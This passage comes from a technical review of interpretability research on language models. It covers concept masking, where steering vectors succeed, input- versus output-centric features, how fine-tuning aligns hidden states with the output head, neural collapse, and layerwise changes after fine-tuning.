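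However, they compared the maps' column spaces. The maps go from features to responses, so their column spaces contain the responses. The result shows that each layer writes to a characteristic subspace, not that it reads from one. Comparing the row spaces would test the hypothesis more directly.

A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a later layer raises the gap by the concept's activation, up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is 3. Changing the activation slightly doesn't affect the gap, and neither does doubling it, but removing the concept lowers the gap by 1. Taking a derivative, amplifying a concept and removing it can therefore give different results for the same concept.

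### Four things a set of concepts can preserve

Bernas and colleagues tested concepts by removing them in seven language models at different stages of pretraining. Four predict the next token: Pythia with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and OLMo-1B. The other three, two sizes of EuroBERT and the French model ModernCamemBERT, fill in masked tokens.

At each of six layers, they decomposed the output of the feedforward part into candidate concepts. They used four methods: singular value decomposition (SVD), ICA, NMF and semi-NMF, which requires only the activations to be non-negative. They then gave each candidate a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and rebuilt the output as

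$$\hat h = b + \sum_i m_i z_i d_i$$

An optimiser chose the mask values on 4,000 texts by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(m) + 0.001 \sum_i m_i$$

The second term charges a small price for each concept kept. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the rebuilding preserves one of four targets:

- **Reconstruction.** The loss is the squared error of the rebuilding, divided by the variance of the original. Always giving the average would score 1.
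- **Fixed-head decodability.** A trained linear translator with an offset carries the layer's output to the model's own output head, much like a tuned lens. The loss is the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities before and after masking.
- **True downstream output.** The loss is again a KL divergence, but the real remaining layers produce the probabilities.
- **Transfer.** A learned map converts the concepts' activations at an earlier checkpoint into those at the final checkpoint. The loss measures how well the converted concepts rebuild the final model's activations.

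With eight checkpoints per model, this makes 5,376 masks. For every mask, whatever its target, Bernas and colleagues put the rebuilt activations into the full model and ran it on up to 3,000 new texts. The table gives medians over the seven models. "Mask size", which they call soft mass, is the sum of the mask values divided by the number of candidates. Relative KL is the KL divergence divided by the model's original loss on the correct token. For example, if the original loss is 3, a relative KL of 0.02 means a divergence of 0.06.

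| Target | Mask size | Relative KL | Accuracy lost (points) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Fixed-head decodability | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| True downstream output | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| Transfer | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

The downstream masks are about an eleventh of the size of the reconstruction masks and reconstruct the activations barely better than their mean would. Even so, using them lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

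The transfer results are harder to interpret because they depend on the decomposition. Transfer should become easier as the earlier checkpoint approaches the final one, since at the end the map only has to return the final concepts unchanged. With SVD and ICA, the KL divergence was lower at the end than at the start in all seven models. With NMF it was higher in five models, and with semi-NMF in six, so the learned map may account for much of the divergence with these two methods.

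### Why a poor copy can preserve the output

Let $\Delta$ be the error in a rebuilt state. The KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities is zero at $\Delta = 0$ and never negative, so its slope there is zero too. The first term that matters is quadratic:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top G\, \Delta, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) J$$

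Here $p$ is the vector of output probabilities and $J$ is the derivative of the output scores with respect to the state. The matrix $G$ gives the output's curvature in each direction, meaning how quickly the divergence grows as the state moves that way. Averaging over texts gives

$$\text{output change} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{curvature along the error} \times \text{squared error}$$

Reconstruction minimises only the last factor. Because the downstream target minimises the whole product, it can allow a large error in a direction where the curvature is low.

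Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state vary independently. Coordinate A has a variance of 9 and a sensitivity (curvature) of 0.01, while B has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 4. Replacing a coordinate with its average has these costs:

| Dropped coordinate | Share of variance lost | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | ½ × 9 × 0.01 = 0.045 |
| B | 10% | ½ × 1 × 4 = 2 |

If only one coordinate can be kept, optimizing for reconstruction means keeping A, while optimizing for the downstream target means keeping B. Keeping B gives a reconstruction error of 0.9, close to the 0.959 in the experiment.

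The approximation is reliable only for small changes. With two equally likely labels, moving A by three units (one standard deviation) changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.044. Moving B by one unit changes it by about 1.3, whereas the approximation gives 2. The approximation still correctly ranks B's effect above A's.

For a classifier that puts nearly all its probability on two labels, this becomes the earlier two-label formula for small steps at the output, except that $w$ replaces the label-difference direction. Here $w$ is the gradient of the gap between the two label scores with respect to the hidden state. GPT-J's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, but on any one text only the error along $w$ matters. At a middle layer, $w$ can differ from the label-difference direction and vary from text to text.

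### How much the small masks show

Bernas and colleagues offer the curvature argument as an intuition and did not measure the curvature. Their per-model results suggest that other factors explain much of the difference in mask size.

| Model | Candidates | Reconstruction mask | Downstream mask | Relative KL, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 257 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 0.051 |
| Pythia-160M | 385 | 75.2% | 22.9% | 0.040 |
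| EuroBERT-210M | 385 | 73.1% | 6.6% | 0.005 |
| ModernCamemBERT | 385 | 73.0% | 0.8% | 0.007 |
| Pythia-410M | 513 | 64.9% | 10.1% | 0.020 |
| EuroBERT-610M | 577 | 57.5% | 2.7% | 0.015 |
| OLMo-1B | 1,025 | 20.8% | 0.6% | 0.033 |

Models with more candidate concepts have smaller reconstruction masks. The fixed penalty of 0.001 for each concept kept would produce this pattern. Dropping every concept gives a reconstruction error of about 1. With 385 candidates, that averages 0.0026 per concept, so most are worth keeping. With 1,025 candidates, the average is slightly below the penalty. The same penalty has a much larger effect on the downstream target if the total KL divergence at stake is small. If dropping every concept gives a divergence of 0.05, the average across 385 concepts is only 0.00013.

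Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust the penalty for this, and that their comparison does not hold mask size or fidelity equal. In 93% of matched cases, the smaller mask also changed the output more. Comparing mask sizes at the same KL divergence would be fairer.

Masking can change the prediction only slightly, partly because the masks apply to a single feedforward output and the rest of the residual stream reaches the remaining layers unchanged. In ModernCamemBERT with ICA, the median downstream mask kept less than 0.05% of the soft mass, less than a fifth of one concept, yet the median relative KL was only 0.006. ICA's offset is the average activation, so these masks almost replaced the feedforward output with a constant. This suggests that one block's output often matters little for the prediction, not that a few concepts in it determine the prediction. By contrast,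 the translator in the fixed-head test receives only the feedforward output, which may be why its masks had to be so large.

A further check compares the selected concepts with the gradient of the loss. Counting only concepts with mask values above one half, the downstream masks kept a median of 7.3% of the candidates, but these accounted for 49% of the total squared gradient. This looks as if the masks had found the few concepts that matter. But simply taking the same number of largest concepts would have captured about three percentage points more. In these models, the concepts with the largest activations are mostly also those with the largest effect on the loss, unlike A and B in the example. (The gradient score includes the size of the concept's contribution, so some of this agreement is automatic.)

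From early to late layers, the effect of masking rose steeply in EuroBERT-210M but showed almost no consistent trend in the Pythia models. Bernas and colleagues summarise these trends with rank correlations, which could not reveal a dip or a peak in the middle layers.

They studied one training run per model and one predicted token per text. Their models were still in pretraining, so the results don't show what a fine-tuned classifier uses. Masking can also produce unnatural states, the same problem Kumar and Ahuja raise about removing concepts.

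### Where steering works

Steering tests a concept by adding it instead of removing it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied when this works, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 26 layers. The prompts had one-token answers and came from five families, such as arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") and geography ("Paris is the capital of"). For each family, Billa chose one target answer and subtracted the average hidden state of the other prompts from the average for prompts with that answer. Adding this difference to the other prompts' hidden states should make the target answer more likely.

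Billa tried every layer and then checked whether a lens could have predicted the best one. The predicted layer was the one where the lens most often gave the correct answer. The table shows how much of the best layer's effect each predicted layer achieved.

| Family | Best layer | Raw logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 100% (layer 24) | 8% (layer 21) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 100% (layer 23) | −2% (layer 25) |
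| Sequence | 24 | 100% (layer 24) | 47% (layer 21) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 99.7% (layer 24) | 88% (layer 22) |
| Geography | 22 | 0.1% (layer 25) | 100% (layer 22) |

The raw logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer in four families, and the tuned lens did so in one. According to Billa, this is because the output head acts on the added vector directly, without a learned correction, so the raw lens measures the relevant alignment. The tuned lens is better suited to finding when information first appears. That would explain why it selected layers that were too early, but not why it selected the final layer for arithmetic.

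The logit lens's one miss, in geography, was also a choice of the final layer, layer 25. When Billa excluded that layer, its choice there was correct too. Always steering at layer 24 is a much simpler rule and does nearly as well, achieving at least 99% of the best effect in three families, 92% in arithmetic and 79% in geography. Lens accuracy and steering effects both increase with depth, so part of their correlation would arise even without a closer connection. Controlling for depth reduced the correlation from 0.78 to 0.51, although the two figures use different kinds of correlation.

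Linear probe accuracy poorly predicted how well steering worked. A logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer in all five families. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. At layer 13, the usual choice of a middle layer, the logit lens never decoded the answer and steering had almost no effect in any family.

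The later layers may still use concepts from the middle of the model. The difference between two averages is only one possible direction, and it may separate the groups without being the direction that later layers use. In Claude, swapping intermediate concepts along the Jacobian lens's directions did change answers, as the previous section described. Later layers could also bring in the answer from other tokens, in which case changing the last token's state too early would have little effect.

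Billa instead argues that many middle-layer concepts are present in a nonlinear form. The evidence is that a small neural network, which corrects the hidden state before the output head, recovers the answers at much earlier layers than the logit lens does. But this network recovered all of the geography answers, while Gemma answered only 60% correctly. The network must therefore have learned some answers in its own training, so its success is weak evidence about how Gemma encodes them.

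To compare concepts, Billa built a more uniform set of two-answer families, including "positive" and "negative" for sentiment. Across 23 or 24 of these families, the logit lens's peak accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models. Many concepts scored near zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation. Among families with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in the three Qwen and Llama models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

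One exception was whether a number is even or odd. The logit lens reached 27% accuracy, but steering did almost nothing. When Billa applied the output head to the steering vector, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than the target.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a model uses a concept. Adding the label-difference direction to a late hidden state will raise one label's score relative to the other's, even if no input text ever shifts the hidden state in that direction. Steering at late layers therefore mostly tests direct alignment, and removing the concept is the better test of what the model relies on.

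### Concepts that detect and concepts that act

The texts that activate a concept may reveal little about its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, the activating texts and the output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

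One study compared descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature with descriptions based on the tokens the feature promotes. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the feature according to its description. For the output test, another model had to use the description to pick out the text generated with that feature amplified from texts generated with two random features amplified. Each kind of description scored higher on its own test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points, and combining them generally improved both results. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature as a mapping from what activates it to what it causes.

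For Le Bail and colleagues' classifiers, only the flip rate tests a concept's effect on the label. The concept names and ConceptSim are based entirely on the inputs, so a concept named "Cybersecurity-Spam" may have a coherent set of inputs but little effect on the label, or an effect that its name doesn't suggest.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the two roles tend to occur at different depths. They applied the logit lens to each SAE feature's direction and took the top 20 tokens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how likely a token from the list becomes when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

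In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern. A layer-8 feature that activates on "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it strongly produced only repetitions of "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

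Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. On a standard benchmark, the average score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55, and at layer 31 from 0.39 to 0.47. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing with lower SAE scores published by earlier researchers. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it.

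Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles. The low scores may also result from the measures, because both start from the logit lens's list of tokens. If a middle-layer feature acts through later layers, the tokens it promotes may not be on that list, and in that case its output score will be low however large its effect is.

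Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by finding the promoted tokens first. They amplify a feature after 100 neutral prompts, record the 25 tokens that rise most in the rankings, and check how many of them each lens predicted. Query Lens, which uses the full product of derivatives, competes with the logit lens and the tuned lens:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
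| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Including indirect effects helps, and the relative gain is larger at earlier layers, where more layers remain to be run. But in the two largest models, the confidence intervals for Query Lens and the logit lens overlap. The tuned lens doesn't help. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training on whole hidden states, which combine many features, whereas the test applies it to one feature at a time. Their formula also adds the lens's constant offset to every feature, although that offset isn't part of any feature's effect.

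Even Query Lens misses about 85% to 91% of the tokens that a feature promotes. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the lens is a derivative, which describes the effect of small changes, and amplification is a large change. Predicting a feature's effect on a whole vocabulary is also harder than predicting its effect on two labels. For a classifier like the fine-tuned GPT-J, there is little need to predict the effect, since one can measure it by removing a concept, running the remaining layers and recording how much the gap between the two digits changes.

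## What fine-tuning changes

Most of the experiments so far used models that had not been fine-tuned for classification. Fine-tuning reduces a loss that depends on the hidden states only through the output head's scores, so the derivatives of that loss show which layers fine-tuning pushes towards direct alignment.

### The gradient at the output head

Let $W$ be an output head with one row $w_k$ for each of $C$ labels, and let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation. The model's probabilities are $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log$ of the true label's probability, and its derivatives are

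$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = W^\top (p - y), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = (p - y)\, h^\top$$

The entries of $p - y$ add up to zero. For a text with true label $c$, the direction in which gradient descent pushes the hidden state is therefore

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \sum_k p_k\,(w_c - w_k)$$

This is a sum of differences between rows of the head. $C$ rows have at most $C-1$ independent differences, so with four news topics the push lies in a space of at most three dimensions. With two labels, it lies along the label-difference direction, even if the hidden state has thousands of dimensions.

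The other derivative gives the update to the head. Each text changes row $k$ in proportion to $(y_k - p_k)\,h$, so a label's row moves towards the hidden states of texts with that label and away from those of other texts. The changes are largest for the texts that the model gets most wrong.

Suppose a harmless tweet has the final hidden state $(0, 1)$ and an offensive one has $(0, -1)$. The head's rows are $(0.5, 0)$ for "non-offensive" and $(-0.5, 0)$ for "offensive", so the label-difference direction is $(1, 0)$. The tweets are separable, but the head gives each label a probability of 50% for both tweets. The table shows the effect of one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5, treating the hidden states as if they could move freely. The angle is between the label-difference direction and the line through the two hidden states.

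| What the step changes | Angle | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90° | 50% |
| Hidden states only | 76° | 56% |
| Head only | 45° | 73% |
| Both | 31° | 78% |

Fine-tuning moves the hidden states and the output head's rows towards each other. The hidden states gain a component along the head's original label-difference direction, and the head's rows gain a component along the direction that separated the tweets before fine-tuning.

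In a real model, hidden states can't move freely, because one set of weights produces all of them. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive a first-order approximation of the change in a text's final hidden state:

$$\Delta h(x) = \eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, W^\top (y_i - p_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the sum runs over the training texts, and the matrix $K(x, x_i)$ describes how a push on text $x_i$ affects text $x$ through the shared weights. If the hidden state were a linear function of the input, $K$ would only rescale the push, and every change would stay within the span of the differences between the head's rows. In a transformer, $K$ can also rotate the push out of that span, so fine-tuning favours direct alignment at the final layer but doesn't guarantee it.

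### Why earlier layers can stay misaligned

At layer $\ell$, the gradient also passes backwards through the remaining layers:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_\ell} = J^\top W^\top (p - y), \qquad J = (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1})$$

In the rotation example, the remaining layers take $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$ and the label-difference direction is $(1, 0)$, so fine-tuning would push harmless and offensive tweets further apart along $(0, 1)$ at the middle layer. This would improve the model's predictions but leave direct alignment at zero.

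The residual stream adds identity terms to $J$, which contribute a push along the label-difference direction at every depth. In the example that push is $(1, 0)$, but the later layers' responses add $(-1, 1)$, which cancels it and leaves $(0, 1)$. The loss does not require the identity terms to outweigh the others. $J$ can also differ from text to text, so the pushes at a middle layer can span many dimensions across a dataset, even with two labels.

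A middle layer can align with an output head if the head is attached there during fine-tuning. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews with the head attached to a different layer each time. The error rate was 11.07% at the first of the 12 layers, 6.83% at the sixth and 5.42% at the last, and it never rose from one layer to the next. Ordinary fine-tuning attaches the head only to the last layer, so it does not require the middle layers to align with the head.

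### New heads and existing label tokens

BERT's new head starts with random rows, so its label-difference direction is also random and probably almost perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes. The first steps of fine-tuning push the hidden states along this random direction.

It is hard to tell how much of the resulting alignment comes from the head. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 classification datasets. On CB, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the norm of the head rose only from 0.951 to 0.960 during training, which suggests that the head hardly moved. But by their first-order calculation, the hidden states' contribution to the initial change in scores was only about 20% of the size of the total change. Both results can hold because the model multiplies the change in the head's rows by a long hidden state, so a small change can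 have a large effect on the scores.

GPT-J's head already has a row for each digit, so the label-difference direction is fixed when fine-tuning starts. It also has rows for about 50,000 other tokens, and these enter the gradient too. Suppose the untuned model gives a harmless and an offensive tweet the same probabilities $p$, with 99% on tokens that aren't labels. The pushes on the two hidden states are

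$$E_A - \sum_v p_v E_v \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_B - \sum_v p_v E_v$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the unembedding vectors of the two digits. The part common to both pushes makes the digits more likely than other tokens. The difference between the pushes is exactly $E_A - E_B$, so the separation of the classes along the label-difference direction starts with the first step, however little probability the labels have.

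A head made of existing tokens may also require smaller changes to the rest of the model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which meaningful prompts were critical for "kernel behavior", where $K$ stays nearly constant during fine-tuning, so the first-order approximation is accurate. With a prompt that lists the options, GPT-J can use connections between questions and answers that it learned in pretraining, which a random head lacks.

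### Training the head first

Ananya Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2022 training a new head on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole model. They argued, according to Tomihari and Sato, that ordinary fine-tuning distorts pretrained features.

In the linear case, fine-tuning changes the features of training texts but not those of texts whose inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs. Suppose pretraining gave modern and old-fashioned insults similar features, and the training tweets contain only modern ones. Fine-tuning moves the features of modern insults along the random head's label-difference direction, and the head adapts to their new position. The features of old-fashioned insults don't move, so the classifier may no longer detect those insults.

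Training the head first reduces this distortion because the initial errors, $p - y$, are smaller. Tomihari and Sato found a second reason, which is that training the head lengthens its rows. On CB, training only the head increased its norm from 0.951 to 24.8. A hidden state must move at least 1 unit to change the score gap by 1 if the label-difference vector has length 1, but it can move as little as 0.04 units if the vector has length 25.

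To test this directly, they rescaled the head before fine-tuning. Larger head norms almost always led to smaller changes in the features. They also tested LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. On RTE, another dataset of sentence pairs, LoRA moved the features an average distance of 10.6 with a new head and 4.63 with a head trained beforehand.

Training the head first and ordinary fine-tuning can both produce direct alignment at the final layer. Training the head first mostly fits the head to the pretrained features, so the separation of the classes may remain modest. Ordinary fine-tuning also reshapes the features around a randomly initialized head. On RTE, LoRA raised Fisher's discriminant ratio, a standard measure of linear separability, from 86 to 2,970. With the head trained first, the ratio was only 21.

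The length of the head's rows also affects some measures of faithfulness. Doubling every row changes no predicted labels, so recovery accuracy stays the same, but the football tweet's score gap rises from 1.5 to 3 and its probability of "non-offensive" rises from 82% to 95%. KL divergence depends on these probabilities, so it is hard to compare across classifiers with very different head norms.

Among Le Bail and colleagues' classifiers, this concern applies mainly to BERT and DeBERTa. GPT-J keeps its pretrained head, so it has no random direction to fit.

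### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a classifier has learned its training set, the head and the final hidden states can align almost perfectly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented this in three image networks on seven datasets, after training accuracy had reached at least 99.6%. Neural collapse consists of four properties:

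1. The final hidden states of each class collapse to their mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
3. Each row of the head becomes parallel to its class's mean.
4. The head chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, the third property makes the label-difference direction parallel to the line between the class means, so the angle in the earlier example would be 0°.

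One can derive the third property in a simplified model that treats the hidden states as free variables and applies the same weight decay $\lambda$ (a penalty on squared size) to them and to the head. Let the columns of $H$ be the hidden states of the training texts. With very small steps, the two gradients at the output head imply that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W^\top W - H H^\top\big) = -2\lambda\,\big(W^\top W - H H^\top\big)$$

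Any mismatch between $W^\top W$ and $HH^\top$ therefore shrinks exponentially, until the head's rows and the hidden states use the same directions to the same extent.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise hidden states directly. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that a model can then shrink the head and enlarge the hidden states without changing any score. This lowers the penalty on the head's weights, so the loss can approach zero without neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists further conditions for collapse, including equally common classes and labels without noise. The offensive-tweet dataset meets neither condition well, since most of its tweets are harmless and people disagree about what is offensive.

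Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in BERT after fine-tuning on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They measured only the first property, using

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

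where $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of the hidden states around their class means, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the means, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. Complete collapse gives zero. Hill and colleagues conclude that collapse doesn't seem to occur within the standard number of training epochs.

The head could still be perfectly aligned with classes that haven't collapsed, because the formula for $\mathcal{NC}_1$ doesn't include $W$. For the two Gaussian clusters in the section on direct alignment, whose centres lie two standard deviations from the boundary, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ is 0.125 at every angle of the head.

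Pretrained language models are even further from collapse, at least if each possible next token counts as a class. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) broke down the variance of hidden states near the output in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was between occurrences of the same next token in different contexts. Differences between ten broad categories of token accounted for only 4% to 12%.

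Abrahao argues that this variation is useful information. If the context affects which token the model should choose within a category, the hidden states in that category can't all be identical. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves a minimum spread proportional to the amount of information the context gives about the choice. The argument doesn't rule out collapse in a classifier that only has to output a label, because there is no further choice to make within the label. But GPT-J starts fine-tuning as a pretrained language model, and a few epochs may leave much of the variation in place.

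Abrahao also shows that the average cosine between class means, a common sign of collapse, can be meaningless. If $C$ class means have equal lengths after subtracting their average, the average cosine between them is always $-1/(C-1)$, or −1/3 for four news topics, whatever the model has learned. Evidence for the second property therefore has to come from how much the individual cosines differ.

### Which layers change

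Older evidence from BERT and related models suggests that fine-tuning for classification changes the last layers most. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied BERT's pretraining output layer to the hidden states at every depth. It recovered more than 80% of the input tokens at most intermediate layers in most of the models, though BERT-large was an exception. Fine-tuning on film reviews, sentence pairs or question answering changed the result only in the last few layers.

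The middle layers stay compatible with the old output layer, but this isn't evidence that they are compatible with the new one. Recovering "bittersweet" from a film review shows that a hidden state still identifies its word, but the state of the classification token may not point towards "positive".

A tuned lens trained before fine-tuning may also fail afterwards, and Kao and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out. If fine-tuning changed only the layers after layer 6, the old lens would give the same output at layer 6 as before, an estimate of the old model's prediction. It would disagree with the new model because the later layers changed, even though layer 6 lost no information. The translator has to be retrained on the fine-tuned model, preferably on classification prompts, before its error can indicate how well a layer translates to the new output.

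In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared concepts, rather than tokens, in BERT, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual model) and ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) before and after fine-tuning. At each layer, they grouped the hidden states of individual words into 600 clusters and called each cluster a concept. They assigned a concept to a label if at least 95% of its words came from sentences with that label.

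Before fine-tuning, all the concepts were neutral. After fine-tuning for sentiment or hate speech, many concepts in the upper layers each belonged to a single label. In ALBERT this began as early as layer 3, since its layers share weights and any update to the last layer also changes the first. Concepts did not regroup by label on MultiNLI, perhaps because single words carry little information about how two sentences are related.

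The clusters from before and after fine-tuning matched best in the lower layers and stopped matching towards the output. Durrani and colleagues conclude that every layer changes substantially, since even the lowest layers matched only partly. However, the overlap was only 52% for BERT at the embedding layer, where words group mainly by their form, so part of the mismatch may come from the strict 95% threshold or from unstable clustering.

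Regrouping by label is evidence of separability but not of direct alignment, because the clusters contain the hidden states of ordinary words and BERT's head uses only the classification token. Durrani and colleagues tested the effect on the output by adding words from the label-specific concepts to the start of sentences. With toxic concepts from BERT's last layer, 59.3% of the additions changed a non-toxic prediction to toxic, while non-toxic concepts reversed a toxic prediction only 8.9% of the time. But a word that appears only in toxic sentences might have this effect whether or not the model groups it with similar words. A comparison with equally toxic words from outside the clusters would help to show whether the grouping matters.

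### Changes in post-trained language models

Recent studies mostly compare general-purpose models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or improves its reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, seems to change concepts at only a few layers. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) represents each concept by the average direction of its examples and tracks that direction at five layers. In a model that answers questions about images, training moved the directions almost entirely in the final layer, by a cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13°. In a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics problems, most concepts barely changed at any layer tracked.

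Supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to training a classifier, may have broader effects. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied the roughly 5% of coordinates with unusually large average activations in a model of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning changed which coordinates belonged to this group more than reinforcement learning did from the same pretrained model. These coordinates can dominate a cosine or a variance, so measures of direct alignment based on either could change after fine-tuning even if the label scores did not. The comparison covers one pair of training runs.

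*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) compares whole sets of concepts at successive stages of training. It uses Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage: supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

At each layer, Specht and colleagues clustered the hidden states of tokens from Wikipedia text. Each token $i$ has a vector $P_i$ of memberships in one model's concepts and a vector $Q_i$ for the other model's. The similarity of two tokens within a model is

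$$s_P(i,j) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P_i - P_j \rVert_1$$

and the score for the two models is

$$\mathrm{CBA} = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\,s_P(i,j) - s_Q(i,j)\,\big|$$

If every token belongs fully to one concept, this is the share of token pairs that both models put in the same concept or both models separate. Suppose one model groups "idiot" with "moron" and "game" with "match", while the other groups "idiot", "moron" and "game" and puts "match" in a separate concept. The models treat three of the six pairs the same way, so the score is 0.5.

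The largest change came between the pretrained model and supervised fine-tuning. The last two stages were the most similar, with similarity scores of about 0.85 to 0.86 at most layers. In most comparisons the score dropped from layer 14 to layer 15, stayed lower until about layer 22, then gradually recovered before dropping sharply at the final layer. Scores stayed above 0.8, which Specht and colleagues take as a sign that most concepts form in pretraining.

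That baseline is less impressive than it looks, because the clustering leaves many tokens without a concept and any two such tokens count as belonging to the same group. If half of the tokens are unassigned in each model and the rest are spread over many small concepts, two unrelated clusterings would score about 0.63. A change in the number of unassigned tokens could also lower the score at some layer even if what the concepts represent stays the same.

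Specht and colleagues also matched individual concepts between the supervised and preference-tuned models. At layer 14, the best matches were mostly sensible, such as month names with month names. At layer 15, more concepts had no match, and one of the closest pairs was "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols". The matching cost helps explain such pairs because it is low for any two rare concepts. Two unrelated concepts that each cover 0.05% of the tokens would have a cost of about 0.001, well below the 0.0025 limit for a match.

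Specht and colleagues infer that the layers after layer 14 are especially important for what post-training changes. This is plausible, but they don't report how well two clusterings of the same model agree at each layer. If concepts are harder to identify reliably at layer 15, the score would drop there even between models that barely differ.

Even a reliable drop in the score wouldn't show that layer 15 is misaligned with the output, because the score compares the same layer in two models without using either model's output head. A rotation that the next layer undoes, like the one in the earlier example, could reduce direct alignment to zero without changing the concepts or predictions. Measuring direct alignment would require applying each model's own output head to its layer-15 hidden states, on prompts with known answers, before and after each stage of training.

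## The drop in the middle layers and its possible causes

Le Bail and colleagues suggest that the middle-layer concepts are misaligned. Their evidence is two curves in an appendix, which plot recovery accuracy and ConceptSim against depth. They did not apply GPT-J's output head to its middle layers or measure alignment in any other way.

### Recovery accuracy by depth

They trained and evaluated ClassifSAE separately at every layer of two fine-tuned classifiers:

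| | Pythia-1B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 28 |
| Numbers in a hidden state | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Task | News topics, 4 labels | Offensive tweets, 2 labels |
| Training texts | 120,000 | about 12,000 |
| Test texts | 7,600 | about 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 81.7% |
| Recovery accuracy at the penultimate layer | 99.4% | 93.2% |

In both models, recovery accuracy fell steadily towards the earlier layers. GPT-J also had what Le Bail and colleagues call "a small dip" in the middle layers, followed by an improvement in deeper ones. They don't report the size of the dip.

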